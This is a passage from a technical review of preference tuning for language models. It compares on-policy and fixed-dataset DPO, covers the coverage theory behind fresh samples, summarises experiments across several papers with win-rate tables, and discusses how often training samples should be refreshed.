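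The policy must also be a linear softmax policy, as in the formula above, with fixed features, and some choice of weights must express the target. Neural networks learn their features, which can change during tuning. If the target lies outside the class, Kim and colleagues say their results hold with an extra error term. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) analyses training with unlimited data when the policy class cannot represent the ideal policy. In that case, reinforcement learning against a reward model still finds the best policy available, but DPO may not, even with online sampling.

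Labels must also follow the true rewards, or the policy will learn the labeller's mistakes.

The most demanding condition is a first batch of at least about C labels. If the original policy in the email example wrote the new-date reply once in a million responses, developers would need about 500,000 pairs to expect one comparison that included it. Until then, the model would only learn to prefer a bare apology to an excuse, however often they sampled and retrained. Kim and colleagues cite proofs that, in the worst case, no method that starts from such a model can avoid this requirement. A better starting model, or good responses from another source, may therefore help more than extra rounds.

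The KL penalty limits the problem in principle. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy can make a response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as the starting model does. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that a learner can sample from its current best estimate, with no bonus for trying uncertain responses, and its total shortfall will grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The limit helps explain this result. But the logarithmic rate leaves out constant factors, including the 22,000, so the bound on the shortfall can still be large.

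Deliberate exploration does not always solve the problem either. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) construct a case with one good response and two bad ones in which an exploring algorithm can keep comparing the bad ones with each other. With β = 0.1 and rewards of up to 1, this has at least a 16 per cent chance of lasting about 11,000 rounds of one comparison each.

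### Adding a designed set of responses

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to avoid the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses, chosen before training so that comparisons between them are informative about every feature. They build this distribution with G-optimal design, a statistical technique that minimises the largest uncertainty in any prediction.

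Two rounds are then enough. In the first, the designed half ensures that the updated policy has reasonable coverage, even if the starting model had almost none. In the second, samples from that policy give an accurate estimate of the features that matter to the ideal policy. The number of labels needed grows as dR²/ε², where d is the number of features, and does not depend on C.

With ten features and the earlier values of R and ε, the formula gives 25,000, compared with 3,900 for ordinary on-policy DPO, although the two theorems measure error differently. The design is therefore most attractive when coverage is very poor.

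This method seems hard to apply directly to a language model, because the calculation covers every prompt and every possible response, and someone then has to produce the chosen texts. The paper's main experiments do not use it. It is easier to apply the principle that a modest amount of varied data from outside the policy can make later on-policy rounds much more useful.

### Experiments by Kim and colleagues

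The paper's experiments test ordinary on-policy training. In the first experiment, Kim and colleagues tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote two summaries per post and a larger reward model labelled them. For comparison, they trained another copy for five passes over the first round's pairs. GPT-5 mini judged the summaries. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model improved substantially, while the comparison copy stopped improving early and then got worse.

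They also tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct for general chat, using a public reward model as the labeller. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 32.0% |
| DPO, three passes over fixed pairs | 41.3% |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.8% |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.2% |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.4% |

On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the fixed-data and on-policy models scored within about two points of each other. REBEL, which resets its reference model each round, peaked at 43.8 per cent in round three and fell to 42.9 by round five. A version with the corrected rewards kept rising, to 44.1. The direction of these differences is consistent with the theory about compounding updates, but the differences are small.

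These comparisons hold the amount of training roughly equal, but the on-policy models learned from five times as many labelled pairs in the first experiment and three times as many in the second. The results are therefore consistent with the theorem but don't test its central claim, which is about how many labels each method needs.

### Earlier accounts of the advantage

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had already analysed repeated labelling with a KL penalty. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d features. For a fixed dataset, its guarantee depends on how well the data covers the ideal policy, and its method has to subtract a penalty from uncertain reward estimates. With repeated batches and deliberate exploration, it needs no initial dataset with good coverage, and the number of labels grows roughly as d²/ε², where ε is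 now the shortfall in the KL-penalised objective.

They also argue that even without exploration, later policies are closer to the ideal policy and so should cover it better. They present this as a qualitative expectation. Kim and colleagues prove it for a particular class of policies and work out the rate. Their design uses two rounds, while the exploration method of Xiong and colleagues needs at least about d rounds.

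Xiong and colleagues compared offline and iterative DPO using equal numbers of labels. They used a 3-billion-parameter model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. Offline DPO used 77,000 labelled pairs. Iterative DPO started with 25,000 of these and added another 52,000 over three rounds. Its average reward was 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO, and it won 67 per cent of direct comparisons. On prompts from a different dataset, the average reward was 2.46 for iterative DPO and 1.71 for offline DPO.

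This is closer to what the theorem covers, and the result favours fresh samples. The evidence is weaker because the reward model supplied both the labels and the final scores, and it tends to score long responses higher. The iterative model's average response length grew from 161 to 263 over the rounds, against 241 for offline DPO, so length may explain a little of the gain. GPT-4 also preferred the iterative model when judging 100 pairs, with 42 wins, 13 losses and 45 ties.

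Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, identify another benefit of fresh samples that does not require labelling them. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the starting model only produces the first two. The ideal policy gives these two probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. DPO's loss depends on the ratio between them, so probabilities of 0.57 and 0.38 fit the data equally well. The remaining 0.05 can go to the third response, which might be gibberish, and no pair in the dataset would reveal the error. Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even if DPO estimates the rewards of the first two responses almost perfectly.

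Reinforcement learning prevents this error because it computes the KL penalty on the current policy's own samples. If the policy starts to write the third response, the penalty rises sharply. DPO lacks this safeguard, so it needs global coverage, which means that the starting model covers every policy that training could produce. Reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, of policies within a limited KL divergence from the starting model. Real language models give every text some probability, so no probability is exactly zero, but very small probabilities cause a milder form of the same problem.

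HyPO, a method based on this idea, runs DPO on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples, which need no labels. For summaries by a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4 to 30.7 per cent. On summaries, HyPO still did worse than published results for full reinforcement learning.

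### The objection that fresh samples add no information

In many training loops, the labeller is a reward model fitted once to a fixed set of human judgements. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that sampling more responses and scoring them with such a model cannot create new information about what people want, because everything the reward model has learned about human preferences came from the original judgements. Fitting a reward model to those judgements can lose information but cannot add any, by a standard result of information theory called the data processing inequality.

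They strengthen the objection with a theorem. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, and both are trained perfectly, then reinforcement learning and DPO arrive at the same policy, whatever the amount or coverage of the data. Training a reward model and drawing fresh samples would then waste computation.

In practice, online DPO beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points across a range of dataset sizes when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to write summaries. Both methods used the same starting checkpoint, human labels, loss and settings. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the original labels, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The reward model could also improve a policy already trained with DPO on the same labels.

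### Why a fixed reward model can still help

Their explanation is that judging is often easier to learn than generating. To judge a path through a maze, a model only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas to generate one it has to choose the right direction at every junction. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to learn to judge but not to generate. Reinforcement learning can then use the judge to train the model to generate, because it searches only among policies that do well by a simple standard. DPO has less guidance because it searches among all policies.

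This explanation is consistent with the data processing inequality. The original labels contain enough information for both methods, but a network trained on limited data learns to judge responses more easily than it learns to write good ones. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited labels, but their datasets were too small to show this.

They tested this explanation against several alternatives. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely improved the online model, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. The online model also kept its advantage when all the original pairs came from a single policy, so the advantage did not depend on training the reward model on more varied data. A reward model much smaller than the policy identified good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which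 suggests that judging summaries is the simpler task.

The two most direct tests removed the difference in difficulty between generating a summary and judging one. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so generating one was hardly harder than judging it, and online training gained about one percentage point at most. The other measured quality with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written reference. Judging a summary well by this measure requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training gained nothing in this test, although another pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly.

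Both results fit the explanation, but could have other causes. A two-word summary leaves little room for improvement of any kind. A reward model without access to the reference gives poor feedback, which would make online training useless under almost any theory. All of this evidence comes from small models writing summaries. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

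The objection applies only to loops that use no information beyond the original labels. If people compare responses from the current model in every round, each comparison adds information, and the coverage argument applies directly because better samples make the comparisons more informative. A judge model or rule-based checker that had no part in the original dataset also adds information, though about its own standards. If the reward model is fitted only once, extra rounds can help the policy reflect more of what the reward model has learned, but they cannot correct the reward model's mistakes.

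The experiment by Xiong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. Besides the two methods already described, they fitted a reward model to the 77,000 fixed pairs and used it to label fresh samples in several steps, with no new labels from the simulated human. This method scored 2.59, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO and 2.67 for the version with new labels. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require new labels, at least over a few rounds. They still rank this method second to collecting fresh human feedback, because a fitted reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes.

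## Experiments comparing fresh samples with fixed datasets

The direct way to test on-policy data is to train one copy of a model on fresh samples and another on a fixed dataset, then compare them. Three papers from early 2024 reported such comparisons, and fresh samples did better in all three. Later work found models and tasks for which fixed data did as well or better.

Much of the disagreement between experiments comes from differences in what the fixed dataset contains. If it contains old samples from the model being trained, or responses very like them, the experiment measures the effect of freshness. Some fixed datasets instead contain responses from other models, including much stronger ones, so the results also reflect differences in response quality.

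### Online AI feedback

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The much larger PaLM 2-L labelled its fresh samples throughout training. The offline copy learned from existing datasets of human preferences, which also supplied the prompts. They tried three losses: DPO, IPO (which pushes the margin between chosen and rejected responses towards a fixed target) and SLiC (which stops pushing once the margin is large enough). Human raters then compared the results:

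| Task | Loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | DPO | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | DPO | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | DPO | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Summaries | IPO | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| Summaries | SLiC | 71% | 27% | 2% |

In training on summaries, the offline DPO model's win rate over the starting model dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, while the online model kept improving. Guo and colleagues used the best saved version of each model for the human comparison, so overtraining alone does not explain the result.

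However, the two copies differed in their labellers as well as their samples. PaLM 2-L may have been more consistent than the people who labelled the fixed datasets, or closer to the raters' tastes. In another test, raters picked the best of four summaries. They chose online DPO 58 per cent of the time, offline DPO 7 per cent, reinforcement learning from human feedback 6 per cent and reinforcement learning from AI feedback 3 per cent; the rest were ties. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback also trains on fresh samples and AI judgements, though it passes the judgements through a reward model, so fresh samples alone were evidently not enough. The experiment is good evidence for the whole method, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the sampling.

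### Fresh samples without new labels

Tang, Guo and colleagues, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), removed this ambiguity by basing both the online and offline policies on the same labels. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human comparisons and used it in place of human judges, first to relabel every pair in the original dataset. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policy, they fitted a smaller preference model to those pairs and used it to label fresh samples throughout training. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss. The large preference model then compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline.

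Policies drift further from their starting point the longer they train, so the researchers compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from that point. The four datasets covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots side by side. The online policies generally did better at the same divergence, and their best results were higher on every dataset. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness.

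Tuning probably did not cause the gap between the online and offline policies. The researchers tried a range of learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline policies, but only one setting for the online ones. However, they did not equalise the amount of computation, and online training used more.

Fresh samples therefore helped even though the simulated human made no new judgements. Swamy and colleagues later tried to explain this by arguing that judging responses is easier than generating them. Tang and colleagues tested five other explanations.

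### Explanations that mostly failed

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better simply because the policy sees more varied responses. They saved everything the online policy wrote during training, along with the labels, and trained a new copy on it. Using the data in its original order reproduces the online run. When the order was random, the new copy did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it saw exactly the same pairs. A small amount of shuffling was harmless, which suggests that samples can be slightly out of date.

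The coverage theorems do not easily explain this result. A method that fully minimised its loss would reach the same policy whatever the order of the data, so the gap must depend at least partly on how networks learn step by step. Chatbot Arena was an exception, where the copy trained on shuffled data came close to the online policy.

To test whether the fixed responses were simply not good enough, the researchers replaced them with pairs written by the finished online policy, which was far better than the starting model, and had the large preference model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, leaving it much worse than the policy that had written them.

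Another hypothesis was that offline policies produce worse responses because they are less accurate at identifying the better response in a pair. A policy trained with IPO or DPO implies a reward for each response, so it can be used to make this choice. The separate preference models were more accurate, at 70 to 90 per cent on their training pairs, whereas the offline policies peaked at about 70 per cent. But more accurate offline policies did not produce noticeably better responses. The online policies scored slightly below 50 per cent on the fixed pairs and still produced better responses than the offline ones.

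The researchers also replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the winning response. The online advantage persisted on two of the three reported datasets but disappeared on Chatbot Arena. With this simpler loss, the shuffled online data did about as well as true online training, so variety may explain the online advantage in this case. Increasing the policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly but did not close it.

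Training on fixed pairs worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs that combined responses from the starting model and an early online policy worked better than pairs that combined responses from the early online policy and the finished one, although the latter pairs were of higher quality. Similarity to the current policy's outputs mattered more than the quality of the responses or the contrast between them.

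The original dataset already had this closeness, because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the starting model on all the responses in it. Their main comparison therefore measures the harm caused by drift during training. It is weaker evidence about datasets written by unfamiliar models, which are mismatched from the first step. The policies were also small by the standards of 2024, and the simulated human both labelled the original data and gave the final verdicts.

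### When good responses are rare

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied when fresh samples matter most. They began with a toy problem in which a response is ten tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward for every response is known. In one version, the highest rewards went to tokens that the starting policy rarely produced, and training on older samples slowed learning considerably. In the other, the policy's most likely tokens were already close to the best ones, and older samples did much less harm.

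They repeated the test with language models, using response length as the quality to improve:

- In one task, shorter was always better, so the policy had to move far from its usual behaviour.
- In another, the ideal was the average length in the dataset, which the policy already produced.
- A third also rewarded short responses, but the researchers truncated most of the responses in the preference data, so that the data looked unlike the policy's own writing.

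The experiments controlled freshness by varying how many samples the policy generated at a time, from 64 to 256, while always using 64 per update. With batches of 64, every update used new samples. With batches of 256, the last 64 samples came from a policy three updates old. Fresher samples gave faster progress on the two tasks that rewarded short responses, but made no clear difference on the task that rewarded responses of average length. On-policy DPO also beat offline DPO on the two short-response tasks and tied with it on the other.

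This fits the coverage argument, because a fixed set of samples already contains plenty of useful comparisons if the policy often writes good responses.

For a more realistic test, Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, and scored the results with a gold reward model. Fresher samples raised the score with both algorithms they tried. In this experiment, they did not vary how rare good responses were, so the evidence for their main explanation comes from the toy problem and the length tasks. A delay of three updates is also much smaller than the gap between a trained policy and a fixed dataset, so these experiments test refresh frequency as much as fixed data.

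Reusing each sample for two training steps improved results when the policy learned by imitating its best responses. With PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the influence of outdated samples, even eight steps did not worsen results.

The paper also separates the effect of fresh sampling from the effect of making rejected responses less likely. Offline DPO beat fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, both on AlpacaFarm and with Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a collection of responses from many models. In the toy problem and the length tasks, using fresh samples and making rejected responses less likely worked better together than either did alone. The gap between on-policy DPO and plain fine-tuning therefore includes both effects, and crediting it all to fresh samples would overstate their benefit.

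### Models that learned more from fixed data

The results in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) are nearly the opposite of the prediction that fresh samples help weak models more than strong ones. That prediction follows from the idea that fresh samples help most when good responses are rare.

They trained three models for two rounds with every combination of fixed and on-policy data. Llama 3 8B Instruct had already been through preference tuning at Meta. Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral 7B, and the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 had only had supervised fine-tuning. The fixed responses came from UltraFeedback, and the on-policy data consisted of two samples from the current model for each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair, so the labeller was the same throughout. These are the length-corrected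 win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed | On-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy | Fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

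Llama 3 always gained more from its own samples. In the first round, Zephyr gained more than twice as much from fixed data as from its own samples, but after that its own samples were far more useful. Phi-2 got slightly worse when trained on its own samples first.

This result conflicts less with that of Tajwar and colleagues than it appears to, because the two studies used different kinds of fixed data. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, the original preference pairs came from the starting model, so responses the model rarely wrote were also rare in the dataset. UltraFeedback includes responses from GPT-4 and other models much stronger than Zephyr or Phi-2. Such a dataset can contain good responses that a weak model would almost never write itself, which illustrates in practice why the theory requires a large enough first batch. Fresh samples are most useful when the current model writes good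 responses occasionally but not often.

*AIPO* (2024) loosely fits the same pattern. It reports that its version of iterative preference training improved Mistral 7B less than it improved Llama 3 8B or Gemma, and concludes that the method needs a strong base model. The paper reused settings tuned on another model, Mistral Nemo, so poor tuning might also explain the smaller gain.

The second fixed round reused the same UltraFeedback pairs, while the second on-policy round used a new set of labelled responses. Llama 3's gain of only 0.1 points from the second fixed round therefore partly reflects the reuse of old data.

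The choice of judge may have raised the scores of models trained on the fixed data. AlpacaEval 2 uses a version of GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with GPT-4's own, and GPT-4 wrote some of the UltraFeedback responses. A model trained on them might pick up a style that the judge scores highly. This bias could not explain why Llama 3 did better with its own samples, but it might exaggerate Zephyr's first-round gain.

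Two rounds are also too few to show which order is best in the long run. Starting with a round on fixed data gave Zephyr faster early gains, but the model might have caught up without it in later rounds. With on-policy data alone, it gained between five and six points in each round, with no sign of slowing.

### The two-stage account

Sun and colleagues propose that preference tuning has two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model has learned little about the labeller's preferences, and training needs diverse pairs. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can already write fairly good responses, and training needs high-quality data. They expect fixed data to be better in the first stage and on-policy data in the second.

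To separate these properties from the question of who wrote the responses, they created a third dataset by sampling pairs from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used it to train Zephyr. The pairs were off-policy for Zephyr. They were also of higher quality than UltraFeedback, since a GPT-4 judge preferred Llama 3's responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 59 per cent of the time after correcting for length. But they were less diverse, according to the researchers' measure. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

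| Source of the pairs | Gain for the original Zephyr | Gain after one round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 samples | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own samples | 5.6 | 12.5 |

Training the original Zephyr on its own samples worked about as well as training it on Llama 3's, and both did much worse than UltraFeedback. This supports the idea that some property of the UltraFeedback pairs mattered more than their authorship or quality. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, both single-model sets became more useful, and Zephyr's own samples beat Llama 3's by about four points when corrected for length. Without that correction, the win rates were almost equal, at 36.9 per cent for Zephyr's samples and 37.0 for Llama 3's.

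"Diversity" may not be the best name for what UltraFeedback provided. Sun and colleagues measured it as the difference between the log-probabilities that the model being trained assigned to the two responses in a pair. This measures how differently the model treats the two texts, which is not quite the same as how varied they are. UltraFeedback often pairs a strong model's response with a weaker model's, so what helped might have been a clear difference in quality.

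### Testing which data to use

The paper also offers a test for choosing between the two kinds of data. Developers sample two responses per prompt from the current model, and the labeller compares each of them with each of the two fixed responses. Developers should use on-policy data if the model's responses win more than half of these comparisons, and the fixed dataset otherwise. With 2,000 prompts, the test takes about 3 per cent as much computing as one pass of DPO over the full dataset.

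Before training, Llama 3's responses won 62 per cent of the comparisons, Zephyr's won 40 per cent and Phi-2's won 23 per cent. After one round on fixed data, Zephyr's share rose to 66 per cent and on-policy data became the better choice, as the test predicted. The test failed when Zephyr's first round used on-policy data instead. Its responses won 58 per cent of the comparisons, but fixed data then added 8.5 points to its win rate and on-policy data added only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the on-policy samples, which is a strange explanation because the test is supposed to measure that quality.

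They extended the experiment to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, both of which did better on fixed data, as the test predicted. Across all five models, with three starting points each, the test identified the better data in 14 of 15 cases. Four of those successes, three with Pythia and one with Phi-2, are weak evidence because the two options differed by less than 0.6 points. Chance could easily produce differences of that size on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 questions. With the SLiC loss, the test was right in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, Llama 3's win rate fell from 28.9 to 12.7 per cent when the researchers used the data the test favoured.

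Training on whichever source the labeller prefers seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but the test provides less support for the claim that there are two stages. Its result depends on the dataset and the labeller as well as the model, so the same model can be in the "first stage" relative to GPT-4's responses and in the "second stage" relative to a weaker model's. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the labeller's faults also affect the choice of source.

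### Mixing the two sources

Developers can also use both kinds of data at once. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, drew half of the training pairs from a fixed dataset and half from the starting model. They compared the mixture with fixed and on-policy data alone, using the same number of pairs, one pass of DPO and two 8-billion-parameter models. A 27-billion-parameter reward model acted as the labeller. The fixed responses came from UltraFeedback and from HelpSteer2, another public preference dataset. They report these length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

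| Model | Dataset | Fixed only | On-policy only | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | HelpSteer2 | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The mixture scored highest every time, and fixed and on-policy data scored almost the same. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 6.03 points over using a single source, but this figure matches only the Tülu 3 results. The average for Llama 3.1 is 3.0. The mixture also outperformed HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to offline DPO, by 1.5 to 3 points.

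The results for Llama are hard to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues. Both groups used UltraFeedback, closely related versions of Llama and the same benchmark, yet on-policy data was 6.3 points better than fixed data in one study and 0.6 points worse in the other. The studies used different labellers and training settings, and either could matter. Li and Khashabi warn that they could not search all possible settings and that the small gap they found might reflect imperfect tuning. A single comparison between two datasets is therefore a poor guide to the size of the on-policy advantage elsewhere.

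Li and Khashabi sampled their on-policy responses only once, before training. Their experiment shows the value of including some of the model's own responses in the data, but it doesn't test repeated rounds.

They also split AlpacaEval 2 by type of question. For Llama 3.1, on-policy data scored 5.7 points higher than fixed data on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, but 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on personal recommendations. They suggest that on-policy data suits tasks with verifiable answers, while open-ended tasks benefit from a wider range of responses. This is plausible, but each category covers only a fraction of the test's 805 questions, and the differences on the open-ended tasks are small.

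Fixed data may help by adding variety, so Li and Khashabi tested whether making the model's own samples more varied would bring the same benefit. With Llama 3.1, raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.9 to 26.2 per cent, and asking the model for different answers lowered it to 21.4 per cent. The responses became more varied but also worse. The mixture gets its variety from other competent models, so it can add variety without the same loss of quality.

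Of the proportions they tested, an equal mix of on-policy and fixed data worked best. They also tried training on part of the fixed dataset, selecting pairs by quality, contrast, dissimilarity or how likely the starting model was to write them. Selecting by quality worked best except when they kept half of the dataset. Mixing the best 40 per cent with an equal amount of on-policy data improved the win rate further. In this experiment, a good response from another model was more useful than one the starting model might have written.

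### Authorship and quality

The formula that Pan and colleagues derived for DPO helps explain these results. It multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies. If β is 1 and the rejected responses are samples from the reference model, the reference model's probabilities cancel out and the ideal policy reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses.

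Whether off-policy data gives better results than on-policy data depends heavily on its source. In the email example, suppose a stronger model supplies the chosen responses and proposes a new date 80 per cent of the time. One round of DPO would then train towards a policy that also does so 80 per cent of the time, while an ideal on-policy round would reach only 15 per cent. If the other model were worse than the student, the on-policy round would come out ahead by the same calculation.

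The formula also suggests why Tang and colleagues got so little from their best policy's responses. That policy wrote both responses in every pair, so most of its good habits appeared equally often in the chosen and rejected responses and cancelled out. If both emails propose a new date, for example, the label can't teach a student to propose one. This is only a partial explanation, since the formula is for DPO and the experiment used IPO. But it means the experiment does not contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that improving the chosen responses makes DPO work better. In another test, Pan and colleagues raised the quality of both responses while keeping the gap between them constant, and the results still improved.

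Pan and colleagues also studied mixtures of fixed and on-policy data, varying the quality of the fixed part. Quality is the right thing to vary because adding on-policy pairs could raise the average quality of a dataset of poor responses but lower that of a dataset of excellent ones. They cite earlier work in cautioning that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

*CroCo* (2026) tunes multilingual models on pairs of their own responses. Training EuroLLM-9B on samples from another model, aya-3B, with everything else unchanged, never improved it by more than 1.7 points over the starting model, and often produced no gain or a slight loss. With its own samples, EuroLLM-9B came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. The paper concludes that the source of the responses, not their quality, explains the difference.

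The swap alone can't establish this, because aya-3B has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM-9B and its responses may have been worse as well as unfamiliar. aya-3B also wrote both responses in each pair, as the best policy did in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. To separate authorship from quality, the experiment would need samples from another model that were at least as good as EuroLLM-9B's own. Sun and colleagues came closer to such a test when they gave Zephyr the Llama 3 pairs, and the advantage of Zephyr's own samples ranged from zero to four points.

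The quality of the labeller can also affect the results. Sharma et al. (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, examined a common recipe in which a model first imitates responses from GPT-3.5 and then learns from GPT-4's judgements. They found that nearly all of the improvement in the second step came from GPT-4 being better than GPT-3.5. Only imitating GPT-4's responses worked better than the two-step recipe.

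The same concern applies to the experiment by Guo and colleagues, in which PaLM 2-L guided a much smaller model. Some of the online model's advantage may have come from access to a stronger model, and training the small model to imitate PaLM 2-L's responses could also have provided that benefit. Fine-tuning a third copy on those responses would have shown how much the fresh samples added.

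## Experiments on how often to refresh the samples

In many comparisons of fresh and fixed data, other models wrote the fixed responses, so the effect of freshness is mixed with the effect of using a different model. To isolate freshness, researchers can have one model write all the responses and vary only how often they update the copy that generates them. The synchronisation interval, s, is the number of training updates between these refreshes, and it ranges from one to infinity, where the copy is never refreshed.

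### From every update to never

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in this way on two tasks. For mathematics, a rule-based checker labelled solutions to problems from NuminaMath, a public collection. For instruction following, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to 1,000 requests people sent to ChatGPT, and DPO trained the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each. In the runs that never refreshed the samples, every response came from the original Llama.

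These are the accuracies on three sets of mathematics problems:

| Samples refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |

Refreshing every 100 updates added about five points on Math500 compared with never refreshing, and refreshing more often added nothing further. The three refreshed models differ too little to rank. The standard errors are a little over one point on Math500 and about five on AMC23, and they cover only the randomness in answering the test, not the variation between training runs.

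For instruction following, the researchers used two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard, and two judges for each:

| Samples refreshed | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Never | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
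| Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Every update | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |

In the first three columns, the models trained on refreshed samples score within five points of one another and at least 19 points above the model whose samples were never refreshed. But in the last column, refreshing every ten updates scored seven points lower than refreshing every update, and only five points higher than never refreshing. Refreshing every ten updates may therefore hurt performance in a way that doesn't show up in the other three columns.

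Fresh samples also helped when Lanchantin and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of DPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. With samples refreshed at every update, GRPO scored 58.1 per cent on Math500 and 75.2 on AlpacaEval 2 with the GPT-4 judge.

### When a longer interval becomes unstable

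Refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked for mathematics but made instruction-following training too unstable. The mathematics runs had more than 250,000 problems and used 64 per update, so 100 updates covered a small fraction of them. The instruction-following runs had only 1,000 prompts and used 32 per update, so 100 updates would go through the whole set three times before a refresh. The KL weight was also ten times smaller for instruction following, which probably let the policy drift further with each update.

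Drift also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate and the refresh interval while training Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Stability depended on the product of the two. Runs stayed stable when it was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. With a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, for example, training was stable when the samples were refreshed every 8 updates but collapsed when they were refreshed every 16.

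Scores can rise before a run collapses, so improvement in a short trial doesn't show that a refresh interval is safe. In the unstable runs, halving the learning rate doubled the time to collapse, which ranged from 32 updates at the highest rate to 320 at the lowest, and the larger model's scores could rise before they fell. Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only at a refresh, and they ran most settings once, so the real pattern is probably less regular than the one they reported.

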